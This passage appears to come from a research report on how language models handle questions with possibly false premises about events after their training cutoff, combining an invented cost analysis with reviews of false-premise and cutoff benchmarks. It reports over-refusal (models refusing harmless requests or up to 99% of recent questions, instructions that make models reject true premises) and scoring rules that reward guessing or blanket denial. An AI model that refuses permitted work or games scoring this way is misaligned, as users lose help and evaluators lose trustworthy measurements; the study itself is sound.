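Yearly counts can't show monthly changes, and predicting an article's wording differs from recalling an event. Still, these results suggest that a model needs to lower *r* only for the months just before the cutoff, not for several years. The length of that period varies by model. The five-month gap between Claude Haiku 4.5's two published dates is one indication of how long it might be.

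### Choosing the reply with the lowest expected cost

The probability alone doesn't determine the reply. The model also needs to know how bad each outcome would be for the user. Here is one invented set of costs, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 10 is a serious error:

| Reply | Cost if the premise is true | Cost if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0 | 10 (wrongful acceptance) |
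| Conditional answer | 1 | 2 |
| Flag only | 4 | 1 |
| Reject | 10 (wrongful rejection) | 0 |

A conditional answer does a little harm when the premise is true, because the user has to read a caveat she didn't need. It does slightly more harm when the premise is false, because the model repeats the mistake and discusses reasons for something that never happened. Flagging the premise without answering is safer when the premise is false, but it gives the user no help when the premise is true.

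Write *p* for the probability that the premise is true. The expected cost of a reply is *p* times its cost if the premise is true, plus (1 − *p*) times its cost if the premise is false:

- plain answer: 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*
- conditional answer: *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*
- flag only: 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- reject: 10*p*

Given these expected losses, a model should reject the premise when *p* is below 1/7 (about 0.14), flag it without answering when *p* is between 1/7 and 1/4, answer conditionally when *p* is between 1/4 and 8/9 (about 0.89), and answer plainly above that. At each threshold, two replies have the same expected loss. Rejecting and flagging are equal when 10*p* = 1 + 3*p*, flagging and answering conditionally when 1 + 3*p* = 2 − *p*, and answering conditionally and answering plainly when 2 − *p* = 10 − 10*p*.

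| Probability that the premise is true | Plain | Conditional | Flag only | Reject | Cheapest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 9.2 | 1.92 | 1.24 | 0.8 | Reject |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 2.0 | Flag only |
| 0.82 | 1.8 | 1.18 | 3.46 | 8.2 | Conditional |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.85 | 9.5 | Plain |

For the undated question, the probability is 0.82 and the conditional answer has the lowest expected loss. For the prominent minister in March 2024, the probability is 0.08 and the model should reject the premise. For a less prominent minister, the probability is 0.31 and the conditional answer again has the lowest expected loss, even though the date is more than two years before the cutoff.

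A model needs a very good memory to justify a rejection. If nine in ten users are right about a resignation before the cutoff, *p* falls below 1/7 only when *r* is above about 98%. If only half of them are right, perhaps because a hoax is spreading, an *r* above about 83% is enough. When the premise is undated, even a model that never forgets an event can justify rejecting it only if a resignation after the cutoff is very unlikely. With *f* at 0.10, rejection is the best reply only if that chance is no more than 1 in 60.

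The October question exposes a flaw in the invented penalties. Its premise has a probability of 0.90, just above 8/9, so the plain answer has the lowest expected penalty. But the reason given in that answer would be a guess, and the zero in the penalty table is justified only if a plain answer is correct whenever the premise is. If stating a guess as fact carries a penalty of at least 1 when the premise is true, the plain answer is no better than the conditional one at any probability below 1.

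The 8/9 threshold therefore applies only when the model could answer well if the premise were true, as with the farewell card or when a user asks what powers a deputy has now that the minister is gone.

Objecting to true premises also does harm. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes a system worse at answering questions in general. The 1 and the 4 in the "true" column of the cost table represent this kind of loss. Since most premises are true, a system that doubts nearly every premise will incur it constantly.

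### How the thresholds move

Multiplying all the costs by the same number changes nothing. Changing one cost moves the thresholds that involve that reply.

| Change to the invented costs | Reject below | Flag only up to | Conditional up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 (0.14) | 1/4 (0.25) | 8/9 (0.89) |
| Wrongful rejection costs 20 instead of 10 | 1/17 (0.06) | 1/4 | 8/9 |
| Wrongful acceptance costs 20 instead of 10 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 18/19 (0.95) |
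| Conditional answer to a false premise costs 4 instead of 2 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 6/7 (0.86) |
| Flagging a true premise costs 2 instead of 4 | 1/9 (0.11) | 1/2 | 8/9 |

Someone who thinks denying real news is twice as bad as the table assumes would no longer reject even the prominent minister's resignation in March 2024, because its probability of 0.08 is above the new rejection threshold of 1/17. Someone who expects users to quickly check a flagged premise themselves would rate flagging as less harmful, and would flag without answering up to a probability of one half.

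Under some penalties, one of the replies is never the best choice. If the penalty for a wrongful rejection is only 5, flagging alone never has the lowest expected penalty, and the model should switch directly from rejecting to answering conditionally at a probability of 1/3. A penalty this low might suit a quiz game, where a wrongful rejection does little harm.

A probability of 0.82 leads to a conditional answer in every row of the table, which is reassuring because nobody knows the true values of *b*, *a* and *f* for a given question. Even if the true probability were 0.41, half the estimate, a conditional answer would still be right under the original costs. An estimate of 0.08 has much less room for error, because rejection would be the wrong choice if the true probability were 0.15.

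### Chow's reject option and confidence targets

Chow (1970) studied a simpler version of this problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, under this rule, the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess is higher than the loss from abstaining. In this literature, "reject" means declining to decide, so it corresponds to flagging a premise rather than telling the user that the premise is false.

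To apply Chow's rule to the minister example, suppose the model can only affirm the resignation, deny it or abstain. An error has a loss of 10, and abstaining has a loss of 2 whether or not she resigned. If *p* is the probability that she resigned, affirming has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) and denying has an expected loss of 10*p*. Both are above 2 when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the model should abstain in that range. The four-reply version splits abstention into a flag and a conditional answer, and the loss for each depends on whether the premise is true.

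Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied similar reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. This is also true of a model with web search when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model with confidence *p*, the expected score of an answer is:

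*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula.)

The thresholds for the minister follow the same pattern. If the model switches from a conditional answer to a plain one, it saves 1 if the premise is true and loses 8 if it is false. A penalty of 8 for a possible gain of 1 corresponds to *t* = 8/9. If it switches from a conditional answer to flagging without an answer, it saves 1 if the premise is false and loses 3 if it is true, so it should be at least 3/4 confident that the premise is false. If it switches from flagging to rejecting, it again saves 1 if the premise is false but loses 6 if it is true, so it should be at least 6/7 confident that the premise is false.

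Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete. They mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. A conditional answer has no obvious place in their scoring scheme, so a model trained on such tests might learn when to say "I don't know" without learning to say "if she has resigned". They also write that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The penalties used in this analysis have the same limitation.

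### Can a model follow a threshold?

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found reasons to doubt that a system prompt instruction such as "reject only if you are 6/7 sure" would work. Moon tested small open models on short factual questions, using a later version of the scoring rule from Kalai's team. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

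Larger models may do better, but not by enough. According to Moon's summary of the later study by Kalai's team, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but all four still scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had always abstained.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a mid-sized open model, uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. When it was given no confidence threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 39% confidence, well below the threshold that a high penalty for mistakes would require. When researchers gave it a threshold, it followed the instruction only partly and gave its own confidence too little weight.

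Software outside the model could apply the threshold instead, but it would need good probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Moon ran into a related problem when he tuned an outside threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another. At 0.75, it did worse than simply giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

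Although these experiments tested whether a model's answer was correct, not whether a user's premise was true, Moon's result suggests that the wording of the available replies can affect a model far more than a number does. Developers could probably achieve more by describing the conditional answer and the kinds of premise that call for it than by stating 8/9 in a prompt.

### What a good conditional answer contains

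Suppose the model's training text covers a budget dispute in the minister's cabinet. A good reply to the undated question might be:

> "My information ends in June 2026, so I can't confirm that the minister has resigned. If she has, the most likely reason I know of is the budget dispute, because she had publicly opposed the cuts. Something more recent could have led to her resignation, though. Her resignation letter or a recent news report should give the reason."

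The reply begins with the model's cutoff, so the user knows from the start that it has not confirmed the resignation, and why.

The rest of the reply has to stay conditional too. A model that begins with "if she has resigned" and then discusses "her successor" or "the crisis since her departure" is treating the resignation as fact again. It should not treat the user's other assumptions as fact either. To answer "Why did the minister resign in disgrace?", the model should make the resignation conditional and leave out the disgrace.

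The model bases its guess on a dated fact from before the cutoff. It can state without an "if" that the minister publicly opposed the cuts, because this was true by June whether or not she resigned later. This is also the most useful part of the reply for a user who has read about the resignation but doesn't know the background. Phrasing the guess conditionally doesn't make it acceptable to invent a quarrel to make the guess more convincing.

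The word "likeliest" and the mention of newer causes show that the answer is a guess. An exact probability would add little. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model output that gives someone's birthday with a stated certainty of 1/365, which is precise but unnatural. A figure such as 82% would be worse here because it would rest on invented priors.

The last sentence tells the user where to look. If the model can search, it should do so before replying. It could also ask her to paste in the report she read.

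Sometimes the model can't give a useful answer even if it assumes the premise is true. When a user asks what the minister said in her resignation speech, a model whose training data ends in June can't guess what she said. A conditional answer would then help no more than a flag if the premise is true, and would still repeat the premise if it is false. Flagging alone is therefore better at any probability where the model would otherwise answer conditionally.

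### Does a conditional answer lend credence to a falsehood?

A user who has heard a false rumour may remember the explanation but forget the "if", and repeat it as fact. A critic could therefore argue that a model should never explain an event it can't confirm.

The invented penalties already include some of this harm, since a conditional answer to a false premise has a penalty of 2 and a flag has a penalty of only 1. Even if 2 is far too low, at a probability of 0.82 it would have to rise to nearly 15 before flagging had the lower expected penalty, and that is more than the table's penalty for confirming the rumour outright. About four in five users who ask such a question have a true premise, and a bare flag helps none of them.

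The objection is stronger when the premise is less likely. If a conditional answer to a false premise has a loss of 4, the model should flag the premise without answering when the probability that it is true is at most one half. The 2 and the 4 are both guesses. An experiment could replace them with measurements by comparing what people believe a week after reading a conditional answer with what they believe a week after reading only a flag.

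The content of the premise matters too. Asking "Why did the minister take the bribe?" accuses a real person of a crime, and explaining her likely motives could harm her even if the answer is conditional. Suppose that, when the accusation is false, a conditional answer has a loss of 20 and a plain answer has a loss of 100. Then the model should flag the premise without answering if its probability of being true is below 19/22, or about 0.86, so even a premise with a probability of 0.82 would get no explanation.

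The model may also lose track of the condition. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported premises to the questions of arithmetic word problems. Some were irrelevant to the calculation, such as where a character was born. Others supplied a number, such as a price that the problem never gave. With an irrelevant premise, a model might point out that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise supplied a price, the same model used it without flagging that it was unsupported.

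A resignation is usable in the same way, because it gives the model something to explain. If the model writes the flag before it discusses the budget dispute, the reply states the uncertainty before the explanation can displace it.

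## Benchmarks of false-premise questions

Since the early 2020s, researchers have built sets of questions with false premises to test whether language models detect them. They label each premise in advance, put the questions to a model and count how often its answers reject the premise. The meaning of the counts depends on how the researchers decided a premise was false and which true premises, if any, they included for comparison.

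### Mistakes that people make on Reddit

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) built *CREPE* from questions on a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, because they wanted to study mistakes that people really make. One user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The most popular reply explained that it isn't stored, because the grid constantly balances supply and demand.

CREPE counts a question's premise as false if the forum's most upvoted comment rejects it. Two annotators read each question with that comment and labelled it, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 8,466 questions, 26% had a false premise. The most upvoted comment is usually good evidence in a forum where most false premises concern science and technology.

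The labels are still debatable. Yu and colleagues asked people to do the same task with web search but without the comment, then examined 44 of the participants' errors. They attributed 43% to real disagreement about what the question meant or whether the mistake was worth correcting, and another 23% to websites contradicting each other.

Yu and colleagues scored detection with a measure called macro-F1, which shows how a test can penalise a model for rejecting everything. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are right, with recall, the share of the relevant questions that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for false premises and the F1 for true ones. Suppose a program calls every premise in the CREPE test set false. Its recall for false premises is 100%, but its precision is only 25%, so the calculation is:

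- F1 for false premises: 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40
- F1 for true premises: 0
- macro-F1: (0.40 + 0) / 2 = 0.20

This matches the score of 20.0 out of 100 in the paper. Random guessing earns 47.8.

| Who or what judged the premise | Macro-F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Program that always answers "false" | 20.0 |
| Random guessing | 47.8 |
| Trained model that sees only the question | 66.9 |
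| Best trained model without the comment | 67.1 |
| Person with web search but without the comment | 70.9 |
| Person who sees the comment | 85.1 |

The best model that wasn't given the comment could use passages from Wikipedia, but it barely outperformed a model given only the question. Yu and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions partly gave away the answer. A model may therefore learn to recognize the wording of mistaken questions without checking their premises.

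### False premises paired with true ones

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, had twenty people write false-premise questions, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Their dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 of these, each with an explanation of the mistake. The writers also changed each question as little as possible to give it a true premise. For example, they changed a request for software that Edison developed to one for software that Bill Gates developed. Because the two versions look alike, a model can't easily do well by recognizing a silly style of question.

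Hu and colleagues deliberately used absurd premises because they wanted to know why models failed on questions that any person could answer. They asked GPT-3 and three other large models of the time whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and all four replied as if tigers laid eggs. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, all four correctly said no. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it when a question's premise contradicted it.

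Training on 256 pairs of questions largely fixed this, raising the share of false premises that the question-answering model MACAW-11B flagged from about 9% to 81%. But the trained model also labelled 24% of ordinary science questions from another dataset as "tricky". Mixing some ordinary questions into the training reduced this to 1.8%, and the model still flagged 72% of the false premises. With the full training set and the same mixture, it flagged 86% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the ordinary questions.

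A benchmark also needs true-premise versions of its questions, because a model can catch most false premises by treating nearly every question as having one. One version of GPT-3 did this. Given no examples to learn from, it caught 98.5% of the false premises, but its overall accuracy was 53.2%. Half of the questions had true premises, so it must have got only about 8% of those right (2 × 53.2 − 98.5 = 7.9).

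The false-premise questions in FalseQA are no longer hard for newer models. Hu and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT already handled such questions well. They attributed the failures of earlier models to not using knowledge the models had. That explanation doesn't apply to a question about a resignation after the training cutoff, because the model has no knowledge of the resignation.

### When a television season is coming to Hulu

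Najoung Kim and colleagues built the (QA)² benchmark in 2023, starting from common search queries. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 602 questions, half of them with questionable premises. Experts and paid online workers labelled the questions.

Search queries are closer to what people ask chatbots than questions about the sun's eyes, but many of them concern things that change. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *MultiHoax*, object that some premises in (QA)² may become true. Their example is "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" *Steven Universe* is an animated series and Hulu is a streaming service. The user assumes that Hulu is going to add the season. With invented dates, the premise could change like this:

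| Date of the question | Situation | Premise | Good reply from someone who follows the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hulu has announced nothing | Unsupported | "Hulu hasn't announced that it's coming." |
| April | Hulu has announced a date of 1 June | True | "On 1 June." |
| July | The season is on Hulu | False in a new way | "It's already there." |

Even in January, "unsupported" is a safer label than "false", because Hulu may have signed a contract that it hasn't announced, and nobody outside the companies could then know that the season is coming.

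Suppose a model's training text ends in February and a researcher tests it in April with the January labels. The model replies, "Season 5 is not coming to Hulu." The researcher marks this as a successful rejection, although the announcement shows that it's wrong. A conditional answer would have been safer, but it might earn no credit under the old labels. The benchmark would then reward a wrongful rejection, an error it wasn't designed to detect.

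### How FreshQA's maintainers revise its answers

Vu's team built the FreshQA dataset on the assumption that answers go out of date. Researchers and freelancers wrote its 600 questions. The main test set has 125 questions whose answers never change, 125 whose answers change slowly, 125 whose answers change within about a year, and 125 with false premises.

For each question, the writers recorded a source and the year the answer last changed, and the team added a date for the next review. The team left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week. In the 2024 edition of *FreshLLMs*, the team promised weekly updates. Between the two editions of the paper, for example, the answer for Brad Pitt's most recent film changed from *Babylon* to *IF*, and the number of Tesla's vehicle models rose from five to six.

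The maintainers can also move a question to another category. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when the paper appeared. If Musk marries again, they will reclassify it as a question with a fast-changing answer. Relabeling keeps the benchmark current but doesn't update a model's knowledge, because its weights stay the same.

Another question in the set is how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner will spend in a Russian prison. Russia released her in 2022, so the premise is false now but was true earlier that year. Both her imprisonment and her release happened after GPT-4's training cutoff, which at the time was September 2021.

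### What FreshQA's graders accept

Human graders scored the replies under relaxed rules, which required the main answer to be correct, and under strict rules, which required every claim to be correct and up to date. Both sets of rules required the model to point out a false premise without hedging. One model replied to the Griner question that it had no information to suggest that she was in a Russian prison. This reply received no credit, the same score an invented release date would have received.

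The strict rules are even harsher on replies that flag the cutoff. Asked how much Musk paid for Activision Blizzard, a video game company that Microsoft bought, a model replied that Musk had not bought it by September 2021, when the model's knowledge ends, and that it couldn't say what happened later. An automatic grader, a language model following the strict rules, marked the reply wrong on the grounds that the remark about the cutoff was unnecessary. Although the premise was false, the caution was justified because the model could not rule out a purchase in 2022, the year Musk bought Twitter.

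The graders did catch one kind of overconfident denial. Asked when Lionel Messi won his second World Cup, a model replied that the premise was invalid because Messi had never won one. It was right to reject a second title but wrong about the first, which he won in 2022, so it earned no credit under either set of rules.

Vu and colleagues also report scores separately for older matters, which makes it possible to estimate how GPT-4 did on newer ones. Under the relaxed rules and without web search, it handled 66.9% of all the false-premise questions correctly and 83.9% of those about matters before 2022. The published percentages fit 124 questions, 93 of them about the earlier period:

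- All false premises: 83 of 124 correct (66.9%)
- Before 2022: 78 of 93 correct (83.9%)
- From 2022 on: 5 of 31 correct (about 16%)

The last line is reconstructed from the other two and isn't a published result. It suggests that GPT-4 was good at spotting falsehoods about the period its training covered and very bad at spotting later ones. Its 26 failures on the later questions may include both confident inventions and honest statements that it couldn't know. The graders gave no credit for either, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 misled anyone.

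Vu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt: "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering." They gave the models search results as well. Under the strict rules, the instruction had these effects:

| Model with search results | False premises handled correctly | Questions with true premises answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3% | 62.5% |
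| GPT-3.5 with the instruction | 59.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 with the instruction | 77.4% | 74.2% |

With the instruction, GPT-3.5 became more accurate on false-premise questions but much less accurate on all others. If 90% of questions have true premises, as in the decision analysis above, its overall accuracy would fall from about 60% to about 30%, while GPT-4's would fall by about 2 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the false-premise column would adopt the instruction for both models.

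### Falsehoods that are harder to spot

Shafiei and colleagues wanted false premises that models couldn't dismiss at a glance. A typical MultiHoax question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where the archer Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio and then notice that no Iranian won that event.

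Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted questions from Wikipedia pages about seven countries. A human reviewer chose and corrected 700 of them, and a second reviewer checked that each contained a falsehood. Each question offers three plausible names or facts and a fourth choice, "I do not know", which is always correct.

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%. Three small open models chose it between 5% and 19% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25%, so four of the six models did worse than chance, evidently because the wrong answers were tempting. These models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence about newer ones.

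A model that answers "I do not know" may lack the information or may have spotted the mistake, so Shafiei and colleagues asked models that chose this answer to pick one of these two explanations, and credited only the second. Under this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23%. The paper doesn't make clear what total the percentages are based on. GPT-4o scored 25% on this follow-up and 23% on the original question, which would be impossible if both were percentages of all 700 questions.

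Every question in MultiHoax has a false premise, so a model that always chose "I do not know" would get a perfect score on the original questions. If it then always claimed to have found a mistake, it would get a perfect score on the follow-up questions too.

Shafiei and colleagues' objection to (QA)² also partly applies to their own dataset. One question asks which of two science awards, the Shaw Prize or the Lasker Award, Venkatraman Ramakrishnan received first. They say the premise is false because he had won neither, but it will become true if he wins both, as with the television season. The wrestling question is safer because its premise concerns a competition that ended in 2016.

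### Does the wording or the plausibility matter more?

People are more likely to accept some false premises than others. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether the same is true of models. They invented events in which a leader of one German party did something at a rival party's conference. In one prompt, they asked whether the audience had applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a leader of the centre-left SPD, spoke at the centre-right CDU's conference.

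The prompts varied in the word or phrase that carries the presupposition, which linguists call the trigger. "Resent" is one example, because "Did the party resent that he spoke?" takes it for granted that he spoke. The prompts also varied in sentence form, the pair of parties, and whether the activity was plausible at a conference, such as a speech, or implausible, such as karaoke. The 23 triggers, 3 sentence forms, 8 party pairings and 2 levels of plausibility gave 1,104 prompts, each of which was run three times.

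GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84.1% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 15.6% and Mistral-7B in 2.4%. (The paper's text gives about 50% for Llama, but its tables show that this is roughly how often Llama accepted the premise.)

GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of the implausible events but only 73.7% of the plausible ones. The type of trigger mattered less than plausibility. GPT-4o accepted the premise in 13.8% of cases with verbs such as "resent" and in 4.2% with quantifiers. But when Sieker and colleagues analysed all the conditions together, the type of trigger on its own predicted only how often GPT-4o gave a vague reply.

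Judging events by their plausibility works well in this experiment because every event in it is invented. The prompt about the Klingbeil speech gave no date for the conference, and GPT-4o rejected the speech partly on the grounds that leaders rarely speak at a rival's conference. Plausibility is a less reliable guide to real events after the cutoff, but the experiment had no prompts about surprising events that really happened.

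### An audit of a model on a personal device

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested a small model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, and an app may show its replies without further checks. The August 2026 audit included 110 questions with false premises and 150 answerable questions as controls.

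The model gave confident made-up answers to 76 of the 110 false-premise questions (69.1%) and wrongly declined only 1 of the 150 controls (0.7%). So it was not cautious enough with questions, although it refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text.

| Model | Confident made-up answers to the 110 false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
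| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

The other models in the table are of similar size, so a small model doesn't have to fail this badly. But the comparison is limited because the other models ran on servers, and because the count includes only answers that a model gave a confidence score of at least 80 out of 100. A model that made up just as many answers but gave them lower confidence scores would look better.

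The grading program counted a reply as a success if the model either declined to answer or challenged the premise. This is fairer to replies that flag the premise than FreshQA's rules are, but the results don't separate admissions of ignorance from outright denials of the premise. That difference matters most when the premise is true and describes an event after the cutoff.

Users were unlikely to notice the made-up answers. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the model's confident correct answers from its confident wrong ones using features that a user can see, such as length and hedging words, but it did barely better than chance. Asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed worked much better, reducing confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%.

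This method seems well suited to events after the cutoff, because guesses about an unknown resignation would probably vary and the app could then admit that it doesn't know. But if the model replies "She has not resigned" every time, its answers are consistent and the check would not flag the denial.

### How a "false" label can expire

The datasets use the same word for premises that are false for very different reasons.

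| Test | Why the researchers treat a premise as false | What could make it true |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE | The most upvoted comment rejects it | New technology does what an old comment called impossible |
| FalseQA | A writer made it obviously false | China joins the European Union, as one question assumes |
| (QA)² | Annotators found it questionable | Hulu announces the season |
| FreshQA | It was false at the latest review | Musk marries again |
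| MultiHoax | It conflicts with facts on Wikipedia | Ramakrishnan wins both awards |
| Trigger experiment | The researchers invented the event | A leader speaks at a rival's next conference |
| On-device audit | It assumes something untrue, such as that a nonexistent thing exists | A company gives a new product the invented name |

Most of these labels are unlikely to become wrong. Questions that assume the sun has eyes or that Edison developed software will still have false premises years from now. Labels on questions about past events usually stay correct too, but officials sometimes revise the record. In January 2023, the US National Hurricane Center lowered the death toll of Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005, from about 1,800 to 1,392. A FreshQA question falsely assumes that the centre increased the toll and asks for the new number. A model whose training ended in 2021 has no record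 of a change in either direction.

*NeoQA* (2025) uses questions about fictional news events, so real news can't make its labels outdated. A language model wrote the false-premise questions, and each false premise had to contradict evidence from the fictional reports. But a model given those reports can check the premise against them, which it can't do with the minister's resignation.

### A high score for denying recent news

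The benchmarks show that models can spot falsehoods about past events they know well. GPT-4 correctly handled about 78 of 93 questions containing such falsehoods in 2023, and GPT-4o rejected most of the invented conference events. The benchmarks also show that this skill varies widely between models. Training or a change of prompt can improve it, but the models then object to more true premises as well.

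Benchmarks of false-premise questions don't show whether a model would accept, flag or deny a true premise about something that happened after its training. A model could do well on most of them by denying any premise it has no record of, as long as the true premises in the test are old and familiar.

Suppose a test has the same numbers of questions as the on-device audit, 110 with false premises and 150 controls, and all the controls concern well-known older facts. (This is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a description of the audit's controls.) The model can refute 80 of the false premises from things it knows. The other 30 concern matters that might have changed since its cutoff. Two invented models take the test:

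- The denier rejects every premise it has no record of. It rejects all 110 false premises, recognizes 149 of the controls and wrongly rejects the one it has forgotten.
- The careful model rejects the 80 premises it can refute and flags the other 30. It also answers 149 controls and flags the one it has forgotten.

Both models score 259 out of 260 when the grader accepts any objection to a false premise, as in the audit. If the grader accepts only a definite rejection, as in FreshQA, the careful model loses 30 points for answering that it can't know whether the premise is true.

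A benchmark could also include 100 true premises about events after the model's training cutoff. A model that denies events it doesn't recognize would reject all of them. A careful model would flag all of them, and the grader would accept this because the model can't verify them.

| Test | Denier | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Old controls, any objection to a false premise counts | 259/260 (99.6%) | 259/260 (99.6%) |
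| Old controls, only a definite rejection counts | 259/260 (99.6%) | 229/260 (88.1%) |
| 100 recent true premises added, any objection to a false premise counts | 259/360 (71.9%) | 359/360 (99.7%) |

If all the controls are old, the denier ties with the careful model or beats it. It wrongly rejects 0.7% of controls, the same as the rate of wrongly declined controls in the audit, even though it denies every piece of recent news. The paired questions in FalseQA catch a model that rejects everything, like the early version of GPT-3, but they might also miss the denier, because it accepts any true premise it recognizes.

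The denier would do much worse with real users. In the decision analysis's invented example, 1,000 undated questions include 450 about real events before the cutoff, 450 about real events after it and 100 with false premises. If the model remembers 99% of the earlier events, it will deny about 555 premises, of which about 455 are true. More than four in five of its denials would be wrong, despite its nearly perfect score on the benchmark.

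## Tests with events after the training cutoff

Researchers have to ask a model about real events newer than its training data to catch it denying everything it doesn't remember. Suppose someone asks in April 2025, "On what date did George Foreman die?" The boxer had died on 21 March. A model whose training ended in 2024 could abstain ("I don't know"), invent an answer ("He died on 3 June 2024") or deny the event ("George Foreman is still alive"). Tests with recent material give good evidence on how often models abstain, less on how often they invent answers and very little on how often they deny real events.

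### Finding the date when knowledge runs out

The Foreman question comes from *LLMLagBench*, a test that estimates when a model's knowledge ends. Its developers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and chose 1,713 by hand, roughly seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news came out, so they discarded those about scheduled events, such as the start of Rosh Hashanah in 2022.

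The prompt tells the model to give only the answer, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another language model scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with a reference answer.

The developers put the scores in order of event date and use an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops, or changepoints. PELT weighs how much better a split describes the scores against a penalty for each split. A common version measures the squared distance of each score from the average of its stretch. Here is how that works for ten invented scores, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0:

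1. Without a split, the average is 1 and the squared distances add up to 8.
2. With a split after the fifth score, the averages are 1.8 and 0.2, and the squared distances add up to only 1.6.
3. If each split carries a penalty of 3, the total with one split is 4.6. This is below 8, so the algorithm accepts the split.
4. Another split could save at most 1.6, which is less than the penalty, so the algorithm stops.

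The penalty keeps a short run of wrong answers from looking like the end of a model's knowledge.

Many models have more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. Its knowledge seems to decline over nearly two years, much longer than the few months that the evidence on memory near the cutoff suggested. But its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% at the earlier changepoint, so part of the first drop may be due to caution instead of missing knowledge.

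### Why refusal ranged from 13% to 99%

After its last changepoint, Gemma 3 4B refused to answer 13% of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%. (Refusals here include other evasive replies.) Three models show how much the pattern varies:

| Model | Refusals before the first changepoint | Refusals after the last changepoint | Average score after the last changepoint, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
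| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% | 0.05 |

*LLMLagBench* attributes the differences partly to size, since the larger Gemma 3 27B refused 46% of the later questions. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B refused 81%, far more than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters.

The way developers train a model to behave as an assistant probably matters more. One version of Mistral Small refused nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong. Other developers trained this model on more text and released their own version, which got full marks on 20 of 252 questions from after its cutoff, partial marks on 27 and no marks on the other 205.

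The scores also give a minimum for how often some models answered wrongly when they could have written "I don't know". Any reply that earns points earns at least 1, so Gemma 3 4B, which averaged 0.14, earned points on at most 14% of the later questions. It refused 12.6%, so at least 73% of its replies were neither refusals nor even partly correct. The same calculation gives at least 49% for GPT-OSS-120B.

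The published figures don't show whether these wrong replies are inventions or denials. Some denials may also count as successes. The developers warn that their grading model could give a high score to the reply "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025", because it sounds reasonable for a model with old training data. That reply would wrongly reject what a user had just read in Foreman's obituary.

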